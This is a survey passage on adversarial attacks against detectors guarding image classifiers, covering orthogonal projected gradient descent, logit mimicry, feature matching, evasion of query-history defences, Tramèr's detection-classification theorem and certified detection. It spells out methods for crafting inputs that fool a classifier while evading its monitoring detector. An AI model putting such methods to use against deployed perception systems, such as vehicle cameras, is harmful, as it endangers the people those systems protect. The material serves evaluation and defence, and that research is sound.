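Suppose a classifier uses two features and outputs "positive" if $x_1 + 5x_2$ is above zero. The average is (2, 0) for the positive class and (−2, 0) for the negative class. Within each class, the standard deviation is 1 for the first feature and 0.1 for the second. The second feature hardly varies in normal data, yet the classifier gives it five times the weight of the first. The detector flags inputs with a squared Mahalanobis distance above 9.21, a threshold that about 1% of normal inputs exceed. The attacker starts at the positive average and wants the classifier to output "negative".

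| Cheapest attack | End point | Size | Squared distance | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the detector | (1.92, −0.38) | 0.39 | 14.8 | yes |
| Detector measures distance to the nearest class | (1.50, −0.30) | 0.59 | 9.21 | no |
| Detector measures distance to the predicted class | (0.70, −0.14) | 1.31 | 9.21 | no |

The oblivious attacker moves the input straight to the boundary, mostly along the second feature, where even a small change is very unusual. The adaptive attacker changes the first feature more and the second less. In the middle row, the detector accepts the input as a slightly odd positive while the classifier labels it negative, and nothing checks whether the two agree. Measuring the distance to the predicted class fixes this and more than doubles the size of the change the attacker needs. Either detector would stop an attacker limited to changes of size 0.5, but only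 the second would at a limit of 1, and neither would at 1.5.

The example also shows how a weak test can make a detector seem effective. With the nearest-class detector and a size limit of 0.8, unflagged attacks exist. Suppose the attacker searches for one by maximising $-(x_1+5x_2) - \lambda s$, where *s* is the squared distance to the starting class. With λ = 1, the best point is (1.50, −0.03), which the classifier still labels correctly. With λ = 0.05, the label changes but the detector raises an alarm. The attack succeeds only for λ between about 0.079 and 0.095. An attacker can try many values, but a researcher who tried only λ = 1 would conclude that the detector had worked.

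Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) addressed this problem in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*. Attacks with several conditions, they found, often put too much effort into one at the expense of another. Their method takes the gradient for one condition and removes the part that affects the other:

$$g_s^{\perp} = g_s - \frac{g_s \cdot g_f}{\|g_f\|^2}\, g_f$$

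Here $g_f$ is the gradient of the classifier's loss and $g_s$ that of the detector score. A small step against $g_s^{\perp}$ lowers the score and leaves the loss almost unchanged. In the example, an attacker who has reached (1.92, −0.38) would move left and slightly up along the boundary. After a distance of 0.44, the score falls to 9.21 at (1.50, −0.30), the unflagged adversarial point closest to the original input. On real networks, the method reduced the detection rate to 0% for four detectors that were among the best at the time.

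### Ten detectors in 2017

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) was the first broad test of detectors against adaptive attackers. It covered ten detectors from seven recent papers. Three used a second neural network to separate normal from attacked images, and three used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. Two relied on other statistical tests, and two on blurring or randomising the input.

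Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors. Six were much less effective than their papers had claimed, even against an attacker who did not know about them, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack. They then gave the attacker white-box access and wrote a separate loss for each detector. Five detectors did not make the attack harder, three made it slightly harder, and the last two helped only on simple datasets. On CIFAR-10, none of the ten forced the attacker to make changes that a person could see.

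One detector added an extra "adversarial" class to the classifier, and another used a separate network trained to label inputs as normal or attacked. On MNIST, they detected 98.5% and 98% of oblivious attacks, respectively. With white-box access, every attack succeeded against both, and the average size of the change to the image rose from 2.05 without a detector to 2.26 and 2.31. On CIFAR-10, the detectors were weak even against oblivious attacks, with a detection rate of 70% at a false positive rate of 40%.

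To attack the separate network, Carlini and Wagner merged it with the classifier. Let $Z_i$ be the classifier's logit for class *i*, and let $Z_D$ be the detector's output, which is positive for a suspicious image. They gave the extra class "adversarial" the logit

$$(Z_D + 1)\cdot \max_i Z_i$$

If the highest logit is 6 and $Z_D$ is 0.5, the extra class gets a logit of 9, so the combined classifier labels the input "adversarial". If $Z_D$ is −0.5, the extra class gets 3 and the original label stands. An ordinary attack that makes the combined classifier output any wrong label other than "adversarial" therefore also evades the detector. The formula keeps the detector's output on a similar scale to the logits. Otherwise, the loss can vary by several orders of magnitude, and no single weight balances it against the size of the change to the input. Carlini and Wagner found that attacks using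 the most obvious loss often made a detector look much stronger than it was.

### A detector retrained 25 times

An engineer might respond by training the detector on the attacks that evaded it. *Are Odds Really Odd?* tried this on the log-odds test, which measures how the logits change when noise is added to the image. The test's developers had reported a TPR of 99% at an FPR of 1%, and they expected an attacker who knew about the test to look for changes to the image that still fool the model under noise.

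That attack was only partly successful. A better one, called logit mimicry, starts by averaging the logits of normal images that the network assigns to the target class, once without noise and once with it. The attacker then changes the image until its own logits match both averages. The loss is

$$\alpha\,\|f(x') - h\|_2 + (1-\alpha)\,\|f(x'+\delta) - h'\|_2$$

where *f* stands for the network's logits, *h* and *h*′ are the averages without and with noise, and δ is the noise. No part of this loss refers to the detector score. The attacker reproduces what the detector measures, so the score becomes normal as a result.

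The experiments used 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images and limited the change to each pixel value to 8 brightness levels out of 255. The attacks fooled the classifier more than 99% of the time. The table gives the true positive rate (TPR) at a false positive rate (FPR) of 5%.

| Detector | Attack | TPR |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds test | Standard, detector ignored | 99.9% |
| Log-odds test | Designed to survive noise | 48.8% |
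| Log-odds test | Logit mimicry | 2.2% |
| Network trained on mimicry | Logit mimicry | 62.7% |
| Network trained on mimicry | Mimicry plus the detector's loss | 1.7% |
| Network retrained 25 times | Logit mimicry | 83.1% |
| Network retrained 25 times | Mimicry plus the detector's loss | 2.9% |

In each of the 25 rounds, the researchers generated new attacks against the current detector and trained it on them. This raised the TPR on plain mimicry attacks, which were no longer aimed at the current detector, from 62.7% to 83.1%, but had almost no effect on new attacks. For those, the TPR was 2.9% at an FPR of 5%, so the detector flagged attacked images less often than normal ones. An engineer who tested only against plain mimicry would have concluded that retraining worked.

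The paper concludes that logits cannot be used to detect adversarial examples at all, but its evidence covers only one classifier, small images and a detector with two small hidden layers. The classifier was also kept fixed, and retraining it might have made such attacks harder to find. A general claim needs a mathematical argument, such as the theorem that links robust detection to robust classification.

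### Thirteen defences that had passed their own tests

According to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, the share of new defences tested against adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. The paper re-examined thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences, some of them detectors and others classifiers meant to give the correct label despite an attack. Almost all had passed an adaptive test, but all thirteen proved much weaker than their developers had reported.

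The new attacks were simpler than those in the original tests and used only known techniques. Many developers had reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence, without adapting it to their own. Others had maximised a loss that measured success poorly, so even a perfect search would have ended at an input that did not defeat the defence. The two-feature example has this flaw at λ = 1, where the loss is highest at a correctly labelled point.

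Feature matching worked well against several of the detectors. The attacker picks a normal image from another class, for example a real speed limit sign, and alters the stop sign until its features at some inner layer match those of the chosen image. If the features matched exactly, all later layers would produce the same output for both images. The classifier would then label the stop sign as a speed limit sign, and any detector that uses only those layers would give it a normal score. In practice the match is only approximate, and a detector that uses earlier layers may still detect a difference.

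The paper's attacks show that the original tests of the thirteen defences were too weak, but better versions of the same ideas might still help. The paper found no universal attack that developers could run as a routine check, so each defence needed its own attack.

### Attacks on novelty scores

A novelty score can be easier to attack than a detector for adversarial examples, because the attacker often has only one condition to meet. A classifier without a class for deer mislabels every deer, so the attacker only has to lower the score. In the simplified network described earlier, the deer had a Mahalanobis distance of 8 because its fourth feature was 4, while 95% of real cars lay within 3.1. Reducing that feature to 1.5 lowers the distance to 3 without changing the logits, so the deer passes as an ordinary car.

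The opposite attack makes a normal input look strange. The attacker only has to raise the detector's score above the threshold, and the classifier's label can stay correct. Both attacks can use PGD with the detector score in place of the classifier's loss. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors* (Lorenz, Fernandez et al., 2024) cites earlier research in which small changes to unfamiliar images got them past many OOD detectors. Training on adversarial examples helped much more with altered normal images than with altered unfamiliar ones.

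Lorenz and colleagues' own experiments asked what happens to novelty scores when an attacker targets only the classifier. They tested 16 post-hoc scores. These are the AUROCs for four of them on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 classifier, where a value below 0.5 means that attacked images usually looked more normal than unaltered ones:

| Score | PGD | FGSM (one step) | DeepFool (smallest change) | PGD in one region |
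|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 0.041 | 0.705 | 0.608 | 0.222 |
| Energy | 0.001 | 0.744 | 0.638 | 0.106 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.557 | 0.684 | 0.581 | 0.484 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.9995 | 0.529 | 0.492 | 0.900 |

Under PGD, 12 of the 16 scores had an AUROC below 0.06. The formula for the classifier's loss explains the result for energy. For logits $z_i$ and true class *y*, the usual loss is

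$$\mathcal{L} = -z_y + \log \sum_i e^{z_i} = -z_y - E(x)$$

so an attack can raise the loss by lowering the energy, and low energy is what the detector treats as normal. Suppose a car has the logits 10, 2 and 1, and PGD changes them to 2, 25 and 3. The loss rises from almost zero to 23, and the energy falls from −10 to −25. The attacker has made the image look extremely normal without knowing that a detector exists. FGSM had the opposite effect on the same score, since its images usually looked stranger than unaltered ones.

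The Mahalanobis score separated PGD images almost perfectly but did no better than chance against DeepFool, which fooled the classifier every time. An attacker could therefore get past this detector by switching to another standard attack, without designing an adaptive one. The result depends on the dataset, since the same score reached 0.796 against DeepFool on CIFAR-10.

Lorenz and colleagues propose testing OOD detectors in four stages, from strong standard attacks to adaptive ones, but they don't consider resistance to adaptive attacks the ultimate goal for such detectors. That is reasonable for a monitor meant to catch mud and stray animals, but it would be a mistake to count it as protection against an attacker.

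### Detectors from 2026

Newer papers usually include an adaptive attack, so the strength of that attack matters. In *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) compare each image with 70 general text prompts about topics such as animals, vehicles and food. An attack may leave the top label plausible but disturb the pattern of similarities across the prompts. The detector condenses this pattern into 43 numbers that describe, for example, how evenly the similarities are spread, whether related prompts respond alike, and how much the pattern changes when the image is slightly shifted or blurred. A small neural network turns these numbers into a score.

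On CIFAR-10, the new detector's AUROC against PGD was 0.989 in the standard test. In a separate test with attacks that took the detector into account, it was 0.824 for PGD and averaged 0.793 over three attacks. The best older detector averaged 0.693 in the same test. But the paper describes the adaptive attack in a single sentence and doesn't give its loss, its weights or its success rate against the classifier, so readers cannot tell whether a stronger attack would push the average well below 0.793.

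If the scores of unattacked and attacked images followed normal distributions with the same spread, an AUROC of 0.793 would mean a TPR of about 31% at an FPR of 5%, and about 12% at an FPR of 1%.

A second, much more detailed paper by the same two researchers, *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026), addresses the fact that a detector that uses a network's internal features stops working when engineers replace the network. GraphRectify takes features from four stages of the network, treats them as points in a graph, and learns how the links between them differ in normal and attacked images. When engineers replace the network, the graph part stays the same and only small adapters change, learning to convert the new network's features into a form the old detector can use. The old network has to keep running alongside the new one, which adds computing time.

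Four adaptive attacks maximised the classifier's loss minus the detector's loss, with both weights fixed at 1. They reduced the classifier's accuracy to 9%. The detector's average AUROC was 0.877, compared with 0.840 for a detector trained from scratch on the new network.

| Attack | Steps | AUROC of GraphRectify |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 0.836 |
| PGD | 20 | 0.874 |
| Carlini–Wagner style | 40 | 0.885 |
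| Improved PGD | 100 | 0.912 |

The detector did best against the attack with the most steps, which is a warning sign. An attack with 100 steps can do everything that a one-step attack can, so it should evade the detector at least as well. One possible reason is that the longer attacks use their extra steps to increase the classifier's confidence in the wrong label. The example with two features shows how badly a fixed weight can fail. Vashagh and Razavi-Far did not try other weights, alternating steps or feature matching, and they acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks remain to be tested. At a fixed threshold, the detector classified 70.8% of images correctly, but the paper gives no TPR at a low FPR.

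Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, test a whole group of images at once instead of judging each one alone. The method compares recent inputs with a reference set of normal images and asks whether both could come from the same distribution. It uses two statistics, both computed from the classifier's features. One compares how widely the features spread:

$$V = \mathbb{E}[\ell(h,h)] - \mathbb{E}[\ell(h,h')]$$

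Here *h* and *h*′ are the features of two randomly chosen images from the same group, and ℓ measures their similarity, which is 1 for identical features. If normal images have an average similarity of 0.7, *V* is 0.3, and if attacked images are less alike, with an average of 0.5, *V* rises to 0.5. The other statistic compares how the features change when random noise is added to the images.

To set the threshold, the software mixes both groups, then repeatedly splits them at random and recalculates the statistic. It raises an alarm if the real split gives a larger difference than, say, 95% of the random ones. This keeps the false alarm rate at 5% if the images are independent draws from the same distribution. An earlier method of this type detected 91% of groups of 100 attacked images but only 59% of groups of 20. USAD detected nearly all groups of ten when the attacker could change each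 pixel by up to 4 brightness levels out of 255.

Zhou and colleagues report that USAD also withstands an adaptive attack, but its guarantee covers false alarms, not missed attacks. Because USAD tests images in groups, an attacker can also try altering fewer images in each group. The experiments included groups in which only 20% of the images were altered, but a single altered frame among a hundred normal ones would be much harder to notice.

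The method suits an online service better than a vehicle. Its guarantee does not hold for consecutive camera frames, because they are not independent. Zhou and colleagues also note that harmless changes in the data can trigger the test, so driving into a tunnel could cause a false alarm. Even if the guarantee held, testing three groups of ten frames every second at a 5% false-alarm rate would produce an average of 540 false alarms an hour.

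### Attackers without access to the model

Most of these results assume white-box access, which few attackers have. Carlini and Wagner also tested an attacker who knew which kind of detector was in use but had neither its parameters nor its training data. This attacker trained a substitute on similar data, attacked it with full access, and used the resulting images on the real system. Because adversarial examples for one network often fool another, these images evaded the real detectors too, so keeping the parameters secret is not enough. Borji's attack likewise transferred to a detector fitted to different images.

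Evading a detector through a substitute is still harder than fooling a classifier alone, because the image has to fool two unfamiliar models at once. An attacker can allow for this by aiming for a score well below the substitute's threshold, though this requires a larger change to the image. Attacks may also transfer less well to a vehicle's software, whose training data and structure are unknown, than they do between small networks trained in the same way.

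Query-history detectors target the other kind of black-box attacker, who learns by sending many similar images. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks* (Feng, Hooda and colleagues, 2023) shows that attackers can use these detectors' rejections to evade them. The attacker first sends test queries to learn how different two images must be to pass. The attacker then searches using only images at least that far apart, although each query gives less precise information. This raised the success rate of standard black-box attacks from almost 0% to almost 100% on several datasets. A service could make the first stage harder by not revealing when it has detected an attack, but then it could no longer simply reject the query.

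### Attackers in the physical world

A physical attacker cannot set pixel values exactly, because distance, angle, light and the printer all change what the camera records. Averaging the gradient over many simulated views, the same technique that works against random noise, helps the attacker find a pattern that survives these changes. But a detector makes an imprecise attack more likely to fail, as the two-feature example shows.

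The smallest unflagged attack, with a size of 0.59, lies exactly on both the classifier's decision boundary and the detector's threshold. A slightly smaller change in the second feature restores the correct label, and a slightly larger one triggers the alarm. If the attacker can control that feature only to within ±0.05, an attack that works across the whole range needs a size of 1.11, almost twice as large. Without a detector, the same imprecision would raise the size only from 0.39 to 0.44. A detector that a white-box attacker can evade on a computer may therefore still stop an attacker who uses a printed sign, particularly if the vehicle sees the sign from many positions.

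However, physical attackers often face no limit on the size of the change. A patch can be conspicuous as long as nobody removes it. Adaptive patches and a printed umbrella have evaded checks on movement and tracking in a substantial share of cases. White-box digital results are best read as a warning about what is possible, since they don't predict how often an attack on the road would succeed.

### Marks of a convincing evaluation

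In a good test, an attack succeeds only if the same image fools the classifier and passes the detector, and the success rate is reported at a low false positive rate (FPR). Separate averages can mislead, because if an attack fools the classifier in 90% of cases and passes the detector in 50%, between 40% and 50% of the images may do both. The test should also include the classifier without a detector, because a detector that only raises the change an attacker must make to the image from 2.05 to 2.26 adds very little.

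Researchers must design the attack for the detector they are testing. They should explain their loss, show that a high value means success, and try several weights and search methods. If the detector's gradient is hidden, they should include attacks that don't need one. Lorenz and colleagues advise against relying on FGSM because its single step is too weak, and Carlini and Wagner caution against testing only on MNIST because some detectors that help there do nothing on more complex images.

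Several simple checks can reveal a weak attack:

| Check | Expected result | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Use more steps | The attack succeeds at least as often | The loss does not measure success |
| Compare white-box and black-box attacks | White-box succeeds at least as often | The gradient is misleading |
| Raise the size limit | Success approaches 100% | The search gets stuck |
| Retrain the detector, then attack it again | The new attack adapts to the new detector | The test uses outdated attacks |

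The third check works because an attacker who can change the image without limit could replace it with a normal image from another class. The classifier would usually label the new image as that class, and the detector would accept it as often as any other normal image. An attack that still fails without a limit is therefore faulty.

For a vehicle, the test should also cover the whole alarm rule, including any vote over several frames, and use recordings in which the object moves through the camera's view. Finally, someone other than the developers should try to break the detector, which is much easier if the code is public. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) examined thirteen defences, all with code available publicly or on request. All but one group of developers replied when sent the results, and every group that replied accepted that the attacks worked.

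## What can be proved about robust detection

A successful attack on one detector doesn't show whether the next will do better. But in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2022) proved that any detector robust to changes of size ε can be turned into a classifier robust to changes of size ε/2. This classifier would be far too slow to run. Still, robust classifiers are very hard to build, so a claim to have a robust detector is much bigger than it seems.

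### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

Treat the perception model and its detector as one function *g* that returns either a class label or the symbol ⊥, meaning "rejected". For a normal image *x* with true label *y*, *g* is robust at distance ε if it labels *x* correctly and returns either *y* or ⊥ for every altered version within ε. The robust risk with detection is the share of normal images for which this fails:

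$$R^{\varepsilon}_{\text{det}}(g) = P_{(x,y)}\big[\,g(x)\ne y \ \text{ or } \ g(x')\notin\{y,\bot\} \text{ for some } x' \text{ with } d(x,x')\le\varepsilon\,\big]$$

A false alarm on a normal image counts as an error, so a detector that rejects everything has a risk of 100%.

The new classifier handles an input *x̂* in three steps:

1. Run *g* on *x̂*. If it returns a label, output that label.
2. If it returns ⊥, search all inputs within ε/2 of *x̂* for one that *g* accepts, and output its label.
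3. If there is no such input, guess.

Suppose *g* is robust on *x* at distance ε, and an attacker has moved *x* by at most ε/2 to *x̂*. The search in step 2 always succeeds, because *x* itself lies within ε/2 of *x̂* and *g* accepts it. The search may find some other input *x*′ first, but by the triangle inequality

$$d(x,x') \le d(x,\hat x) + d(\hat x,x') \le \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon$$

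so *g* can only label it *y* or reject it. Every accepted input that the search can find therefore has the right label. The classifier fails at ε/2 only on images where the detector already fails at ε, so its robust risk is no higher. Its accuracy on normal images is at least as good as the detector's.

A one-dimensional example shows why the distance halves. Let normal stop signs lie at 0 and normal speed limit signs at 6. The detector accepts inputs within 1 of either point and rejects everything in between, which makes it robust at ε = 4.8. If an attacker moves a stop sign to 2.4, the classifier searches from 0 to 4.8 and finds only accepted inputs labelled "stop". If the attacker moves it to 3, the classifier searches from 0.6 to 5.4 and could return "speed limit".

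Tramèr compares the construction to error-correcting codes. If a sender transmits each bit three times, the receiver can detect up to two flipped bits but correct only one. Only 000 and 111 are valid messages, so if two flips turn 000 into 011, the receiver can tell that there was an error. But 011 is closer to 111 than to 000, so the receiver would wrongly correct it to 111.

The search makes the classifier impractical. For CIFAR-10 images and an ε of 8 brightness levels, it covers changes of up to 4 levels, which leaves nine possible values for each of 3,072 numbers, or about 10²⁹³¹ images. A gradient search might find an accepted image quickly, but it could also miss all of them.

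### From a robust classifier to a robust detector

The converse also holds. A classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be made into a detector that labels the input *x̂*, then searches everything within ε/2 of *x̂* for an input the classifier labels differently. If the detector finds one, it rejects *x̂*. Otherwise it outputs the label.

Suppose this detector accepts an altered image *x̂* with a wrong label, although *x̂* lies within ε of *x*. Then every input within ε/2 of *x̂* has that wrong label, including the midpoint between *x* and *x̂*. But the midpoint is also within ε/2 of *x*, so the classifier was not robust on *x* after all. (The proof needs a midpoint, which exists for pixel distances but not for every metric.)

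Turning a robust classifier into a detector this way lowers accuracy on normal images. The detector rejects every normal image for which the classifier labels some image within ε/2 differently, so its accuracy on normal images equals the classifier's robust accuracy at ε/2. The best CIFAR-10 classifier in Tramèr's comparison had a robust accuracy of 79% against changes of up to 4 brightness levels. The resulting detector would cover changes of up to 8 levels, but it would reject or mislabel 21% of normal images, or about two frames every second for a camera running at ten frames a second.

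Together, the two theorems imply that some limits on classifiers also apply to detectors. If no classifier for a task can combine a certain accuracy with a certain robustness at distance ε, no detector can combine them at 2ε. (The paper gives the second distance as ε/2, but its theorem supports 2ε.) Limits on computing time do not transfer, because the constructions in the theorems take so long to run.

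### A plausibility test for published claims

The theorem lets a reader compare a new detector with robust classifiers, which have been tested much more thoroughly. For example, Miller and colleagues published a detector in 2019 whose results amount to 75% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a Euclidean distance of 2.9. If those results were correct, the theorem would imply that a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at a distance of 1.45 exists, but the best known classifier at that distance reached 30%.

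Tramèr made this comparison for 14 published detectors, five of which are in the table. Most of the developers had reported separate error rates, so he added up the false-positive rate, the share of missed attacks and the classifier's ordinary error rate. This overstates the risk because one image can count twice, so the developers' implied claims may have been even stronger.

| Detector | Data | Limit ε | Claimed accuracy with detection | Best classifier at ε/2 |
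|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues (2019) | CIFAR-10 | 2.9 (Euclidean) | at least 75% | 30% |
| Raghuram and colleagues (2021) | CIFAR-10 | 4.0 (Euclidean) | at least 56% | 10% |
| Mahalanobis score | CIFAR-10 | 20 levels per value | at least 81% | 59% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | 1.0 (Euclidean) | at least 67% | 54% |
| Log-odds test | CIFAR-10 | 8 levels per value | at least 66% | 79% |

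Twelve of the 14 detection results implied a classifier better than any known at the time, though none of the papers claimed to have found one. This happened mainly because most developers had tested only fixed attacks, and Tramèr treated their results as estimates of the worst case. Some developers might object that they never claimed so much. Even an adaptive test can go badly wrong. Raghuram and colleagues also tested their detector on MNIST, letting the attacker change an image by a distance of up to 8.9. That is more than the average distance from an MNIST image to the nearest image of another digit, so an attacker could simply swap one digit for another.

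The log-odds test is one of the two detectors that passed the comparison, yet logit mimicry defeated it. Passing therefore doesn't show that a detector's claim is true, although an implausible claim is still a reason for suspicion.

The argument also has a gap, because the implied classifier may use unlimited computing time, unlike known classifiers, and perhaps a slow classifier could be much more robust. Tramèr considers this unlikely because adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, so the difficulty seems to be a shortage of data rather than of computation. This evidence comes from current methods and does not prove the point, and he leaves open the possibility that a detector is a breakthrough.

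The classifiers in the comparison date from 2021 or earlier, and any better one narrows the gaps. A modest improvement in robust accuracy would be enough to match the 67% implied by feature squeezing, but matching the figure implied by Miller and colleagues' detector would take an increase from 30% to 75%. Anyone who applies the test to a new detector should use the best classifier available at the time.

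A single AUROC is not enough for the comparison, because it does not give the two error rates at any one threshold. For example, *Protego* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports an AUROC above 0.95 on each of six common attacks against vision transformers. This measures the average separation on those attacks, and readers cannot convert it into a robust accuracy.

### Attacks outside the theorem

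The proof needs a measure of distance that obeys the triangle inequality, and the size of an adversarial patch does not. Adding a 20 × 20 patch to the top left corner of a 224 × 224 image changes a region of 400 pixels, and adding another to the bottom right changes 400 more. The triangle inequality would allow a total of 800, but the smallest square that contains both patches is the whole image, with 50,176 pixels. The same steps still prove the weaker result that a detector that withstands any two patches yields a classifier that withstands one, because the search can undo the attacker's patch and add at most one of its own.

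Sensor attacks, by contrast, are limited by light, timing and electronics, and they can change pixel values by a very large amount. If pulsed light darkens a mid-grey CIFAR-sized image by 80%, every value falls from 0.5 to 0.1, and the darkened image is a Euclidean distance of about 22 from the original. Guarantees for CIFAR-10 often cover distances of about 0.5. An ε large enough to include the darkened image would also include ordinary pictures of other classes, so no detector could be robust at that distance.

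The theorem also does not apply to unfamiliar objects such as the deer. They have no correct label, so the definition of robust risk does not cover them.

### Certified detectors

A certified classifier can prove for individual inputs that its label stays the same within a certain distance. This makes the converse construction practical, because the detector can accept an input if the proof succeeds and reject it otherwise. Tramèr compared a certified classifier with a certified detector that another team had developed, both on CIFAR-10:

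| Certified classifier | Certified detector |
|---|---|
| 39% at 4 brightness levels | 37% at 8 levels |
| 33% at 8 levels | 32% at 16 levels |

The detector covers changes twice as large with almost the same accuracy, as the theorem predicts. These proven percentages are far below the 56–81% listed in the earlier table, which developers of CIFAR-10 detectors claimed without proof.

Randomised smoothing is one way to obtain such proofs. The software adds random noise to many copies of the image and averages the score of each class. *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) gives the test for one version of the method. Class *k* keeps its lead under every change up to a given size if

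$$\underline{A}_k > e^{2\rho}\,\max_{i\ne k}\overline{A}_i + (1+e^{\rho})\,\delta$$

where $\underline{A}$ and $\overline{A}$ are lower and upper confidence limits for the averages, and ρ and δ describe how well the noise hides a change of that size. If ρ is 0.5 and δ is negligible, the leading class needs 2.7 times the score of the runner-up. Scores of 0.8 and 0.2 pass, but 0.6 and 0.4 do not. The proof holds with a chosen probability, since the averages come from a sample.

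Each prediction requires hundreds to thousands of runs of the network, according to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). At 500 runs per frame, processing ten camera frames a second would require 5,000 runs every second.

Their own method uses the Lipschitz constant *L*, which is the most that the network's output can change per unit of change in the input. Let the margin *q* be the gap between the highest and second-highest logit. At the original image *x*, the true class leads the attacker's class by at least *q*(*x*). At the altered image *x̂*, the attacker's class leads by at least *q*(*x̂*). The attack has to move the difference between these two logits by the sum of both margins, and for Euclidean distance that difference can change by at most √2·*L* per unit. Therefore

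$$q(\hat x) \le \sqrt{2}\,L\,\varepsilon - q(x)$$

With *L* = 1 and ε = 0.5, every successful attack ends at a margin of at most 0.71. A detector that rejects all inputs with a margin up to 0.71 is therefore fully certified, whatever method the attacker uses, but it also rejects every normal image with a margin that small. If the guarantee only has to cover normal images that the detector accepts, a threshold of 0.354 is enough. Those images have margins above 0.354, so a successful attack on one of them ends at a margin below 0.354 and is rejected. This threshold is half the first one, which is the same factor of two as in Tramèr's theorem.

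Zhang and colleagues report certified detection of all attacks within the limit on CIFAR-10, using a network built to have *L* = 1. They also report the lowest false-positive rate of the certified detectors they compared. But networks built to have *L* = 1 are less accurate than ordinary ones.

For ordinary networks, known bounds on *L* are too loose to be useful, so Zhang and colleagues estimate it near each input. Their simpler detector runs PGD on the incoming image *z*, staying within ε, and arrives at a second image *z*′. It then computes

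$$L' = \frac{q(z)-q(z')}{\sqrt{2}\,\varepsilon} \qquad\text{and rejects } z \text{ if}\qquad q(z)+q(z') \le \sqrt{2}\,L'\varepsilon$$

where both margins refer to the label of *z*. Inserting *L*′ into the second formula reduces the condition to *q*(*z*′) ≤ 0, which means that PGD has changed the label or produced a tie. The detector attacks its own input and rejects it if the attack works.

The original image *x* lies within ε of *x̂* and has a different label, so with a perfect search the detector would reject every successful attack. PGD is not a perfect search, and an adaptive attacker could look for adversarial images from which it fails to find an image with a different label. The detector also rejects every normal image that PGD can successfully attack within ε, and for an ordinary network this can be nearly all normal images.

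On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, Zhang and colleagues found that their detectors rejected every attack they tried within the limit. But at ε = 0.5, their second detector, which also uses a nearby point with a very large margin, had an FPR of 93.6%. Adversarially training the network lowered this to 32.2%, with a TPR of at least 99%. On a vision transformer at ε = 0.1, the method had a TPR of 100% and an FPR of 3.6%, compared with 89.5% and 11.2% for an earlier detector. However, ε = 0.1 is so small that, spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image, it allows each colour value to change by less than a tenth of one brightness level.

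Zhang and colleagues also count how many rejections have a formal proof. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, this was 62–82% of the successful attacks. The proof holds if *L*′ is at least as large as

$$L^* = \frac{q(\hat x)+q(x)}{\sqrt{2}\,\|\hat x-x\|}$$

which contains the original image *x*. Researchers have that image in an experiment, but a vehicle does not, so it cannot tell which of its alarms the proof covers. The percentage also describes the attacks in the test, and an attacker could aim for the rest. A more cautious estimate of *L*′ raised the share by up to 34.8 percentage points, at the price of more false alarms and a longer running time. Detection was 9–20 times faster than randomised smoothing on ImageNet.

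### Certified detection of patches

To detect adversarial patches, software can use masks instead of distance. It covers one part of the image at a time, as simpler patch detectors do, but it chooses the masks so that wherever a patch of the permitted size is, at least one mask hides it completely. It raises an alarm if any masked version gets a different label from the full image.

Suppose every masked version of a normal image gets the correct label. An attacker then adds a patch that changes the label of the full image. One mask hides the whole patch, and with that mask applied, the attacked image is identical to the masked original, so it gets the correct label. That label differs from the label of the full attacked image, which triggers the alarm. The proof does not depend on the pattern on the patch.

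Hiding any 32 × 32 pixel patch in a 224 × 224 image with 64 × 64 masks takes six mask positions in each direction, or 36 masks. Including the unmasked image, the model must run 37 times per frame, or 370 times a second at ten frames a second. The guarantee no longer holds if the patch is larger than planned, or if the attacker uses two patches that no single mask can cover.

The simple proof also fails for any normal image whose masked versions get different labels, for example because a mask hides most of a distant pedestrian. In *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025) identify such images, along with those the classifier gets wrong from the start, as the main weakness of earlier methods. Their method, HiCert, extends the guarantee to many of these images by analysing which masked versions get a wrong label and how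 an attack could exploit them.

Certified recovery is a stronger goal than detection because the system must output the correct label despite the patch. Detection only has to produce a warning, but *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) points out that detection-based systems often have to use their fallback. For a vehicle, that could mean slowing down each time a mask hides a small but important object.

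### Bounds on novelty scores

A guarantee for an OOD detector could limit how far an attacker can move its score. If no attack within ε can change any score by more than γ, an anomalous input that scores more than 2γ above a normal one stays above it, even if the attacker lowers the first and raises the second. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) turns this into a lower bound for the AUROC under attack:

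$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{attacked}} \ge P[\,\text{gap} > 2\gamma\,] + \tfrac12 P[\,\text{gap} = 2\gamma\,]$$

The AUROC was 0.88 for the ten made-up frames used to introduce it. With γ = 0.15, only 16 of the 25 pairs have scores more than 0.30 apart in the right direction, so the guaranteed AUROC is 0.64.

The paper studied how confident vision-language models are in their answers, not OOD detection, and none of the confidence scores it tested met a useful bound of this kind. A score that misses the bound can still be useful, since the average separation can remain even when some inputs move further than γ. But it does not provide this kind of worst-case guarantee.

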